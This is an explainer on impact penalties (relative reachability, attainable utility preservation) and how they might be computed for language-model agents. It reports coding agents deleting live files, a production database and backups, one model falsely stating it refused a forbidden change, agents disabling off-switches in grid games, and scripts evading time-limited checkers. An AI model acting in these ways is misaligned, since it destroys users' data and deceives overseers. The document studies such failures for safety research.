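# Computing reachability and attainable-utility penalties for language-model agents that act through text, shells and APIs

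## What the penalties measure and what they need in order to be computed

An impact penalty lowers the score of an agent's action in proportion to how much the action changes what can still be done afterwards. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties as a general remedy for side effects, which are changes an agent causes that its task did not call for. The two best-known penalties, relative reachability (2018) and attainable utility preservation (AUP, 2019), came out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Researchers first tried both in grid games with a few dozen states. Language-model agents now work on real machines, where they issue commands to a shell, the text interface of an operating system, and call online services through application programming interfaces (APIs). Whether the same penalties can be computed for these agents depends on what the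 formulas contain.

In September 2026, for example, a developer had a coding agent repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, a job that included rebuilding a testing environment. The folders contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions, so badly that the developer could not recover the file history. The whole incident took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*.

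The agent emptied the live folders as a side effect of its task, which was to rebuild the test environment. The developer could have forbidden that deletion in advance, but nobody can list every folder, account and setting that an agent should leave alone. An impact penalty is meant to cover them all without a list, by measuring lost options in general.

Both penalties assume a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning. At each step the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state based only on s and a, and a reward r(s, a) scores the step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 that arrives n steps from now counts as γ^n. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect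 if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on.

### Relative reachability

An obvious penalty for irreversible damage would check whether the agent can still get back to where it was. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, objected that such a check gives the same answer for one broken vase and for a hundred. Once a task requires any irreversible step, the agent has already paid the full penalty and has no reason to be careful about the rest. Their alternative looks at every state the agent might want to reach, starting from this quantity:

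R(x; y) = the maximum over policies of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y, and E is the expected value. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has reachability 0.9 and a state two steps away 0.81.

The penalty compares the actual state c with a baseline state b, here the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. With n states in total:

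penalty = (1/n) × the sum over all states s of max(0, R(b; s) − R(c; s))

Each state contributes its lost reachability to the penalty, or zero if it has become easier to reach. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the penalty, so λ sets how much task reward it gives up to avoid one unit of penalty.

Four states are enough for a worked example. A crate can be at the left, middle or right of a wall, or in a corner. The agent can push it between neighboring positions along the wall in either direction. From the middle, the agent can also push it into the corner, where it can't be retrieved. The crate is now in the middle and stays there if the agent does nothing. We set γ = 0.9.

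| State to be reached | Reachability after doing nothing | After pushing right | After pushing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate at the left | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Crate in the middle | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Crate at the right | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Crate in the corner | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

For the push to the right, the losses are 0.09, 0.1 and 0.09, which average 0.07 over the four states. For the push into the corner, they are 0.9, 1 and 0.9, which average 0.70. The penalty for the irreversible push is ten times as large, although nobody told the agent that corners are bad. With γ = 1, distance no longer matters, so the penalty is 0 for the push to the right and 0.75 for the push into the corner.

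Suppose also that the crate blocks the way to a goal worth 1, and that pushing it right forces a detour that reduces the reward by 0.2. At λ = 1, the detour scores 0.8 − 0.07 = 0.73 and the short cut scores 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so the agent takes the detour. At λ = 0.1, the detour scores 0.79 and the short cut scores 0.93, so the agent pushes the crate into the corner. The agent switches to the detour when λ rises above about 0.32.

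The weight has to separate side effects from intended effects, because the formula does not do so itself. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette. Breaking eggs is irreversible and incurs a penalty, but making an omelette requires it, and a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. Walking through a vase to save a few steps gains too little to outweigh the penalty. This works only if the designer has put task reward and penalty on compatible scales.

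Their experiments include a grid version of the crate problem. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, it can never restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the far side of the box even if it pushes the box back. The simple return-to-baseline penalty was therefore at its maximum in every case, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer, safe route. They tried eight values of the weight, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best one for each penalty. That kind of search depends on being able to replay the same small world for thousands of episodes.

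### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces "which states can the agent still reach?" with "how well could the agent still do at other goals?". Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for tasks it has not been given and serve only to measure whether its options have changed. Auxiliary reward i has its own Q-value Qᵢ, the attainable utility for that goal. The penalty for taking action a in state s is:

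penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The no-op is the action that stands for doing nothing. Because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary, the designer divides the penalty by a scaling term, for instance the total attainable utility after doing nothing:

scale(s) = the sum over i of Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The agent then optimises r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

In the crate world, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the crate is at the left, and another gives 1 for every step it is in the corner. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing has a Q-value of 8.1 for each goal, and the penalty is scaled by dividing it by their sum, 16.2. Pushing right lowers both values to 7.29, so the penalty is 1.62, or 0.10 after scaling. Pushing the crate into the corner lowers the left-hand goal's value from 8.1 to 0 and raises the corner goal's from 8.1 to 9,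 so the penalty is 8.1 + 0.9 = 9, or 0.56 after scaling. Relative reachability would not count the 0.9, because it is a gain.

The penalty counts gains because of shutdown, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better able to do what its designers want. An agent may predict that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Since it could achieve none of the auxiliary goals once switched off, disabling the switch raises all of its Q-values compared with the no-op. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, but taking the absolute value makes it one of the most heavily penalised actions available. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that contains a later text of the same work, reports that full AUP left the off-switch alone in a test, while a variant that penalised only decreases did not. Krakovna and colleagues found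 the same difference in their own shutdown experiment with a no-action baseline, but they also pointed out that penalising every gain in ability leaves an agent less room to bring about changes that people would welcome.

Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals in the 2019 work needed little resemblance to anything a person cares about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, 30 per trial by default, and found that five were enough in the grid where the agent can wedge a crate into a corner. Their explanation is that attainable utilities rise and fall together. A broken machine or a blocked corridor makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the designers' true goal.

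The scaling term also makes the weight λ easy to interpret in these games. Reaching the goal ends the episode and removes every auxiliary option, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task. The experiments used 0.67. Outside games that end this way, λ has no such threshold, and a designer can't work out which value to pick from the formula or its derivation.

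### The future-task reward

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives the idea from a different premise, that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. The agent receives an extra reward for its ability to complete a future task, drawn uniformly at random from the possible goal states. A goal that is N steps away counts as γ^N. This reward alone gives the agent a motive to interfere. If a person is about to eat a dish of sushi, every future task that involves the sushi is about to become impossible, so the agent gains by taking it away. The paper therefore filters the future tasks through a baseline. An imaginary reference agent starts from the state that the default course of events would have produced, and the real agent earns the reward for a goal only when both have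 reached it, so the slower of the two sets the discount. In a deterministic world this yields the same incentives as relative reachability. In the sushi game, the agent interfered once per episode without the filter and never with it.

### Four assumptions

The formulas are short, but each of them takes several things for granted. The table sets out where.

| Assumption | Relative reachability | AUP | Future-task reward |
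|---|---|---|---|
| States that can be listed | Needed for the average over all states | Needed only for the tabular version | Needed for the exact version; a sample of goal states can stand in |
| A simulator | Needed to find the baseline state | Needed to catch delayed effects | Needed for the default course of events, unless experience of the no-op can stand in |
| Learnable values | Reachability for every pair of states | One Q-function per auxiliary reward | One value function per goal state |
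| A harmless no-op | Defines the baseline | Appears in the formula | Usually serves as the default policy |

The list of states is the most restrictive requirement. Exact relative reachability needs a number for every ordered pair of states, so a world of a thousand states requires a million numbers. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a set of representative states instead. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A small neural network that estimated the values from sampled goals could run on that puzzle, and left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. On the two-box version, the exact method fitted in memory and avoided every side effect, while the network left about 0.5 per episode, so approximation reduced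 safety even in a game that fits on a small grid.

Even a complete list helps little when the world is partly random. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) observe in *SafeLife 1.0* that nearly every state an agent visits in such environments is unique. After any action, it is then practically impossible for the agent to return to exactly the same state, so the reachability of exact states can't be used to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

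The penalties use a simulator because the baseline is something that did not happen. In the 2018 experiments, a perfect model of the environment supplied the outcomes of doing nothing. AUP can work without a simulator when effects are immediate, but it then underrates delayed effects. In the shutdown game, the operators switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the first-step Q-values of disabling the switch and doing nothing differ by only 1. Comparing the agent still running with the agent shut down would give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount used, γ = 0.996. To obtain the larger figure, the agent has to simulate its action followed by several steps of inaction and compare the result with a no-action rollout, a run in which it does nothing from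 the start. The version of AUP without a model failed this test because it could not make that comparison.

An agent needs practice to learn Q-values. Turner and colleagues ran 6,000 episodes per trial, 4,000 of them with purely random moves, so that the agent could learn what was attainable. During those episodes it wedged crates and ran into people by chance, which was acceptable because each episode started afresh. The method constrains the trained policy but does not prevent damage during training.

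The no-op has to be harmless because its penalty is zero by construction, so a heavily penalized agent drifts towards inaction. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of a self-driving car that stops steering because it computes this to be the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues use a car to illustrate a second problem. On a winding road, the default outcome of doing nothing is a crash at every moment, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in a car that would be wrecked anyway.

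### How far scaling went before language-model agents

The most ambitious test of these penalties before language-model agents used SafeLife, another grid game but a far less orderly one. Its cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent moves around, adds and removes living cells, and earns points for building patterns in marked places or clearing red ones. Nearby green patterns are fragile and earn nothing, and disturbing them is the side effect that the benchmark measures. The score is the distance between the green cells at the end and the green cells that would have been there without the agent, so zero is perfect. A benchmark board has 26 by 26 cells. Even if each cell could only be alive or dead, there would be 2^676 possible boards, roughly 10^203,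 which is too many to average over.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents did the tasks well but did poorly at preserving the green patterns. Side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as the agents stopped wandering, then stayed level as the agents became more skilled. A crude penalty for each cell that differed from its starting value helped on still boards. On boards with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, the agent learned to destroy the spawners so that the board would stop changing.

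*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. Random rewards over single states did not work in environments this large, because no agent could learn their Q-values. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the resulting images were used to train an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. This one compressed each image to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. A second network learned the Q-values for that reward over a million steps. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent learns to stand still if λ starts too high. The random-spawner task and the more crowded of the two still-board building tasks used somewhat different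 schedules.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, still board | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, still board with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns, still board | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, board with random spawners | 39% | 111% |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the set. On the spawner board, the per-cell penalty usually earned no reward, while AUP did the task better than PPO and disturbed less than half as many green cells. On two of the still boards, however, the per-cell penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP but also earned less reward. AUP used modestly more compute than PPO, at 8 GPU-hours per run compared with 6.

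Other findings make it hard to say why the method worked. In the gridworlds, agents with more auxiliary rewards had caused fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one reward did well and four or eight did worse, which Turner and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues also evaluated the agents on the same boards used for training, eight to a set. Side effects tended to increase with the number of boards, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO even when every episode used a new board.

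The SafeLife experiments therefore removed the need to list the states and relaxed the need for a simulator, since the penalty compared two learned Q-values without simulating anything. They still required a no-op action and at least five million steps of practice in a world that resets on demand, a scale that only a game allows. The SafeLife paper describes environments without a no-op as an open problem and partly observed ones as untested.

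### An agent that acts through text

A language-model agent runs in a loop. The model receives a text that contains the user's request, a description of the available tools, and a record of every command so far with its output. The model writes a continuation, and a surrounding program extracts the command or API call, executes it, appends the result to the record and runs the model again. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, as the practical interface for such calls. A service can use the protocol to label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are advisory. The SafeLife agent chose among at most ten actions, whereas a language-model agent's action can be any string the model can write.

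Of the four assumptions, the list of states fails completely. Even a modest disk has too many possible contents to enumerate, and the text the model sees is not the state. In the case of the 48,000 files, the outcome depended on the fact that certain folders were pointers to other folders. The file system recorded this, but the agent acted as if it did not. The relevant state can also extend well beyond the machine. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A company with intact backups can reverse the loss of a database, but the agent had also deleted the backups.

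AUP's way of learning Q-values does not work for language-model agents. An agent cannot take a million practice steps per auxiliary goal on a company's live servers, and Q-values learned on one company's systems describe only those systems. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list the dependence on optimal auxiliary Q-functions among AUP's main limitations. For language-model agents, they keep the sum of absolute differences from a baseline action but replace the Q-values with arbitrary scores, such as ratings from smaller models. This makes the sum computable but changes what it measures, because a rating of how safe an action looks may not reflect which tasks the agent could still carry out afterwards.

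An operator can simulate some of a language-model agent's actions by copying a folder, a container or a whole virtual machine, running the command on the copy and inspecting the result. This is more faithful than any learned model of a gridworld. The operator cannot test a payment or an email this way, because they cannot copy the payment network or the person who receives the email.

The agent always has a literal no-op, because it can issue no command, but whether the no-op is harmless depends on when the agent uses it. Doing nothing before the first command usually leaves things as the user had them, but stopping halfway through moving a customer database between servers can leave the customers with no working database.

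## Deciding what counts as the state of the environment

Relative reachability averages over every possible state, so computing it on a real machine requires a definition of a state. The most literal definition is the exact contents of memory and disk. One megabyte of disk holds 8 million bits, so it has 2^8,000,000 possible configurations, a number with about 2.4 million digits.

Averaging over a sample of these states would not fix the exact formula, because the states include clocks and logs. Suppose a machine logs every command with the time, and nobody can erase the entries. If the agent runs `ls`, which only lists files, every state it can then reach contains that log entry, and no state it could have reached after doing nothing contains it. R(c; s) is therefore 0 wherever R(b; s) is above 0, and the penalty is the average of R(b; s) over all states. Deleting the home folder would get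 the same penalty.

Two runs that should be identical can leave different data on disk. *Themis* (Son, 2026) describes a tool that tests Linux file systems from beneath the operating system and controls the clock they read. Son compared the disks byte for byte after two logically identical runs and found three sectors that differed, because the file system generates random identifiers for itself. When Son masked the fields holding these identifiers, no sectors differed.

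A penalty needs a rule for when to treat two states as the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people value, but the designer still has to decide which differences matter.

### A declared list of fields

The designer can list the fields that matter, such as file contents, table rows, permissions and running jobs, and ignore the rest. Some benchmarks for agents that use business software already work this way. The software behind *Agent-Diff* (2026) takes a snapshot of each database table before and after the agent's run and sorts the differences into inserted rows, deleted rows, and rows with the same identifying key but new contents. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, also matches rows by key, leaves out columns that change on their own, and counts irreversible changes outside the task's scope as damage. When Khurdi replayed runs from fresh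 copies of the same database, only the columns that hold clock times varied.

The comparison should cover the final contents, not the steps that produced them. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that two change logs can differ byte for byte even when the final tables are the same, for example because the database wrote the rows in a different order. Its remedy is to sort the rows of every table and compare a short fingerprint of the result.

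A declared list takes little compute, is exact, and can be read by anyone, but it misses any change to a field outside the list. Metis, an earlier file system checker, ignores file times as noise. Son found that one configuration of the Linux file system ext2 stores every date after January 2038 as the same moment in that month, a fault that no comparison without file times can detect.

Nobody can write a complete list of state fields in advance for an agent that might be given any task. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) proposes that the agent build the list as it works, one statement about the world at a time. This works better for planning than for an impact penalty, because a list built around the task will tend to leave out the fields where side effects occur.

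### A learned embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. Two states then count as the same if their embeddings are close enough. Nobody has to list fields, and "the agent is at (1,2)" counts as the same state as "located at x=1, y=2". *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses this property in its estimator, EELMA.

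A small difference in wording or appearance can have large consequences. Tools that test websites automatically must also decide whether two states are the same, so that they can recognise pages they have already tested. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible errors. A tool that treats equivalent pages as different wastes time on repeats, and one that merges different pages misses functions it should have tested. In an impact penalty, the first error would cause false alarms and the second would miss damage. Liu and colleagues compared six rules for matching pages and found that strict rules suited one family of testing tools and coarse rules suited another, so a threshold that works in one system may not work in the next.

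In *Action-Conditioned Bisimulation for GUI Agent Memory*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared two rules for deciding which web pages count as the same state. They gave a small language model a memory of past clicks on ten web navigation tasks, and the memory pooled experience from pages it treated as the same state. The agent succeeded in 72.3% of test episodes without any memory and in 70.8% when the memory merged pages that looked alike, a difference that could be chance. It succeeded in 78.2% when the memory merged pages only if the clicks tried on both had led to matching results. Merging by appearance can fail because two tabs of one widget can look nearly identical although only one contains the link the agent needs. The appearance rule did worse even though it merged fewer pages, so a stricter similarity threshold would probably not have fixed it. The experiment was run only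 once, with one model.

### Equivalence by tasks

Zhang and colleagues' better rule compares the effects of actions. A penalty on lost options can go further and treat two states as the same if the agent can do the same tasks from both. AUP already works this way, because its penalty is zero when every auxiliary goal is as attainable after the action as after the no-op.

Whether two histories count as the same state depends entirely on the tasks used to test them, and the designer has to choose a limited set. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines a state of the environment as the set of all histories that lead to the same predictions for every future test. Printing the log is one such test, and it distinguishes a machine on which somebody has run `ls` from one on which nobody has. Allowing every test therefore brings back the problem of exact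 states.

In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much detail is irrelevant to a limited set of tasks. They searched for short programs that condense an agent's record of its actions and observations, and kept those that let the same agent succeed about as often as with the full record. In text-based simulations of household chores and school science, the condensed records cut the model's average input by up to 71% and 57% respectively. Success rates changed by +1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). But these programs keep what the agent's own task requires, while an impact penalty needs information about tasks the agent has not been given. Someone has to choose those tasks and test whether each is still possible.

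### One command under each rule

The command `git clean -fd` deletes all of a project's files and folders that Git does not track, except those Git is set to ignore. Suppose it deletes 400 compiled files, which a build command can recreate, and one settings file containing the machine's only copy of a test database password.

| Rule | What the designer compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declared list, tracked files only | Files that Git tracks | Same state |
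| Declared list, all files | Every file in the project | 401 deletions |
| Learned embedding | A short description of the project before and after | Probably the same state |
| Equivalence by tasks | Whether the agent can build the program, run its tests and connect to the test database | Different state: one task of three is lost |

Comparing complete file lists detects the deletion but mismeasures its importance. Deleting only the compiled files would score 400 and deleting only the settings file would score 1, although only the second does harm. The task rule ranks the two correctly, but only because somebody thought to include a task involving the database. Without that task, it would also show no change. A sensible combination is to run the file comparison, which is quick, after every command and to test tasks only when it finds a difference.

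### What the agent cannot see

All of these rules need access to the state, but the agent usually sees only what a command prints. With its quiet option, `git clean` deletes files without printing their names. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) instructs a checking model that a tool may return only "success", omit stored fields or hide side effects.

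Agents often miss the damage they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files. In 68% of the reports that covered actual or demonstrated harm and recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent's own account can also be false. In Khurdi's experiments, one family of models made a forbidden change to a database while stating that it had refused, so a penalty computed from the transcript would have been zero.

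Researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent does not know the state and instead holds a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to beliefs. Each of k auxiliary utilities uᵢ gives a state a score between 0 and 1. If b is the belief before an action and b′ the belief after it, the penalty is:

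penalty = (1/k) × the sum over i of |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here E_b[uᵢ] is the average score under belief b. In the Git example, suppose the three tasks are the auxiliary utilities and the agent is 90% sure that a colleague has a copy of the password. The expected score for connecting to the database falls from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. The true loss is 0 if the colleague has a copy and 1/3 otherwise. If the agent is 99% sure and wrong, the penalty is only about 0.003, so overconfidence makes the agent underestimate the harm of a destructive command.

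The formula can also miss a change because it averages over the possible states before comparing. Suppose the agent thinks backups are equally likely to be on or off, and it runs a command that flips the setting. For a utility that is 1 when backups are on and 0 when they are off, the average is 0.5 both before and after the command, so the penalty is 0 even though the setting has changed. Averaging the size of the change over the possible states would instead give 1.

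### What Nayebi's theorems guarantee

Nayebi aims for a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi divides the agent's utility into five parts, called heads, and the belief-based penalty is the fourth. In order of priority, the heads reward deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The heads are weighted so that task reward can never outweigh impact. If task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest non-zero penalty is 1/30, the low-impact head needs more than 60 times the weight of the task head.

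The first theorem covers a single round, in which the agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or shut the agent down. Every optimal policy then waits for the human, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. The proof assumes that a zero-impact option exists. A task like making an omelette may not have one, and with these weights no reward can outweigh the impact penalty for breaking the eggs.

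Real systems would have to learn the heads from data, so the other two theorems allow for errors in learning and planning. Over a single round, the chance of a failure grows in proportion to the error. Over T rounds, the bound is also multiplied by the sum of 1/γ^t for t from 0 to T − 1. The weights alone can satisfy the theorem's conditions only if γ is below one third, and Nayebi suggests clipping rewards for higher values of γ. At γ = 0.3, the multiplier is about 73,000 for just ten rounds, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny, and coding sessions can run to hundreds of steps.

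The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments with an agent. For current language models, Nayebi proposes computing the low-impact head as a distance between the model's internal representations. These representations are a learned embedding, so the distance would share the weakness of the appearance rule. Nayebi says work remains on tool-using agents that run for hours and on open-ended actions such as writing code.

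### Scoring an arbitrary script

A single action of a language-model agent can be a whole script, so a result by Nayebi applies. It proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide for every other program whether it eventually stops. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and does something catastrophic if P stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore decide whether P stops for every P, which Turing showed is impossible.

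The same argument applies to a script that runs P and then deletes the home folder. *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (2007) proves the general version, Rice's theorem, for programs in C and in Bash, a widely used shell language. Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, and deleting a file need not affect a program's output. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends this kind of limit to observable behaviour, including the operations a program carries out. A real machine has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every configuration, but even a megabyte has far too many to check.

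This still allows a correct score for `git clean -fd` and for most scripts that agents write, but it rules out a scorer that is right about all of them.

Nayebi shows that the problem becomes manageable if the checker simulates only a fixed number of steps ahead. The checker runs the simulation repeatedly and estimates how often the agent causes a violation. In the proof, it reports "safe" if the estimate is below one quarter, although the formal definition of safe is a rate of exactly zero. An agent that causes a violation in one run out of ten would therefore usually pass. In Khurdi's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar violation rate, pushing through a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs (16%). More simulations allow a stricter threshold but cannot establish that the rate is zero. For example, 300 runs in a row without a violation rule out only rates above about 1%, with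 95% confidence.

A checker with a time limit also misses anything a script does after the limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) illustrates this with a "slow copy" of a program, which wastes as many steps as the checker observes and then does what the original does. A script that schedules a deletion for next week escapes the check in the same way, even if nobody meant to deceive the checker.

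Another option is to analyse the script without running it. Shseer, a tool that looks for shell scripts that might delete system folders, uses a description of what each command requires and changes. *Caruca* (2025) presents a way to derive such descriptions automatically, by running commands and recording their system calls and the files before and after. This analysis has no description to use when a script downloads a program and runs it. The designer then has to choose a default penalty, and a default of zero would let an agent avoid the penalty by putting its commands inside a program that the tool cannot analyse.

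## Choosing the baseline and defining "do nothing"

After deciding which differences between states matter, the designer chooses a baseline. The effects of this choice are easiest to see in a single case.

At 9:00, an agent starts moving an online shop's customer records from an old server to a new one. It closes the shop's order page so that no order goes missing, pauses the nightly backup so that it can't interfere with the copying, and copies the records in batches. By 10:00, it has copied half of them. Meanwhile, colleagues working in the same database have erased the records of 20 customers who asked the company to delete their data, and have changed 50 prices.

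### Four baselines

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines: the starting state, inaction from the start, and stepwise inaction. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of impact penalties, also discusses future inaction. In the table, s₀ is the starting state, s_t is the state after t steps, I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and I^t means t such steps in a row.

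| Baseline | Formula | In the shop at 10:00 | Changes that count towards the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The database as it was at 9:00 | Everything since 9:00, including the erasures and new prices |
| Inaction from the start | I^t(s₀) | Order page open, backup on, nothing copied, 20 customers erased, 50 prices changed | Everything the agent has done since 9:00 |
| Stepwise inaction | I(s_{t−1}) | The present state without the latest batch | The effects of the latest command |
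| Future inaction | I^τ(s_t), for τ = 1, 2, … | The hours after 10:00 if the agent never acts again | The effects of whatever the agent does next |

### Interference

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent incurs a penalty for the 20 erased customer records, because they existed at 9:00. It can reduce the penalty by restoring the records from last night's backup, or by locking its colleagues out before they erase more. Researchers call it interference when an agent prevents or reverses other people's changes for reasons unrelated to its task.

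Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in the sushi game, where the agent could reach its goal equally fast whether or not it took the dish away. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is interference, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline, and close to 1 with either inaction from the start or stepwise inaction.

Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues formally defined an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, with the task reward removed and only the penalty or the future-task reward left, any policy scores better than the baseline policy. An operator can use this as a practical test, because an agent with no task should gain nothing by acting. In the shop, an agent with no task and the starting-state baseline would still gain by blocking the erasures.

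Krakovna and colleagues proved that their filtered future-task reward passes this test in deterministic worlds, but the people an agent works with are less predictable. In one example, a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should still avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. It therefore has to compare its result with what this person was about to do, not with an average over what people might do. A simulator can reuse the same random numbers in the agent's run and the baseline run, but the researchers say it is unclear how to do this outside simulators.

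The shop has a partial substitute, because its database can log every change colleagues make. An operator can apply the 20 erasures and 50 price changes to a copy of the 9:00 database and use the result as the inaction baseline. This baseline becomes inaccurate when colleagues react to the agent. If support staff spent the hour answering complaints about the closed order page, the log contains work they would not have done otherwise.

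Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that in an environment sensitive to small disturbances, any action leads to a state very different from the baseline, so every action gets a high penalty and the agent stops acting. Lowering the penalty weight lets it act again but also allows real side effects. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two single runs, but knew of no method that had implemented this.

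### Offsetting

Using inaction from the start as the baseline can lead to a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own earlier effects. Suppose the agent finishes the migration and collects its reward. The baseline still has all the records on the old server, so the agent continues to incur a penalty for the difference. It can end the penalty by moving the records back, which undoes the result the user asked for.

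In the 2018 test for offsetting, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was inaction from the start and the discount factor was below 1, the agent with the relative reachability penalty took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. With no discounting and a penalty on losses only, it didn't put the vase back. Taking the vase off was reversible, so there was no penalty to offset. By the same reasoning, an agent with this version of the penalty would have no reason to reverse a migration that left every earlier option open.

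Offsetting becomes more harmful with time because, as Naiff and Goel note, people may have made decisions based on the change. If the shop's staff have spent a month building reports on the new server, moving the records back destroys their work.

Stepwise inaction avoided both faults in every grid game where Krakovna and colleagues tested for them. The agent incurs the penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. The baseline has remained popular for this reason. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that a starting-state baseline penalises changes the agent did not cause, and that a baseline of inaction from the start can penalise the same behaviour repeatedly.

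### Delayed effects

Suppose the agent schedules a job that will wipe an old server and its records at midnight. Just after the command, the only change is a new line in a schedule. The records still exist and the agent could still cancel the job, so it has lost no options compared with the state that doing nothing would have produced. The agent also incurs no penalty when the records disappear at midnight, because the stepwise inaction baseline is then doing nothing at 23:59, which also leaves the server empty.

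The operator needs two no-action rollouts to catch the loss, usually run on copies of the machine. One starts from the state after the command, and the other starts from the state where the agent did nothing instead. After midnight, the old server is empty in the first rollout and full in the second.

The designer also has to decide when to compare the two. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later steps:

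rollout value of x = (1 − γ) × the sum over k ≥ 0 of γ^k × V_x(state after k steps of inaction)

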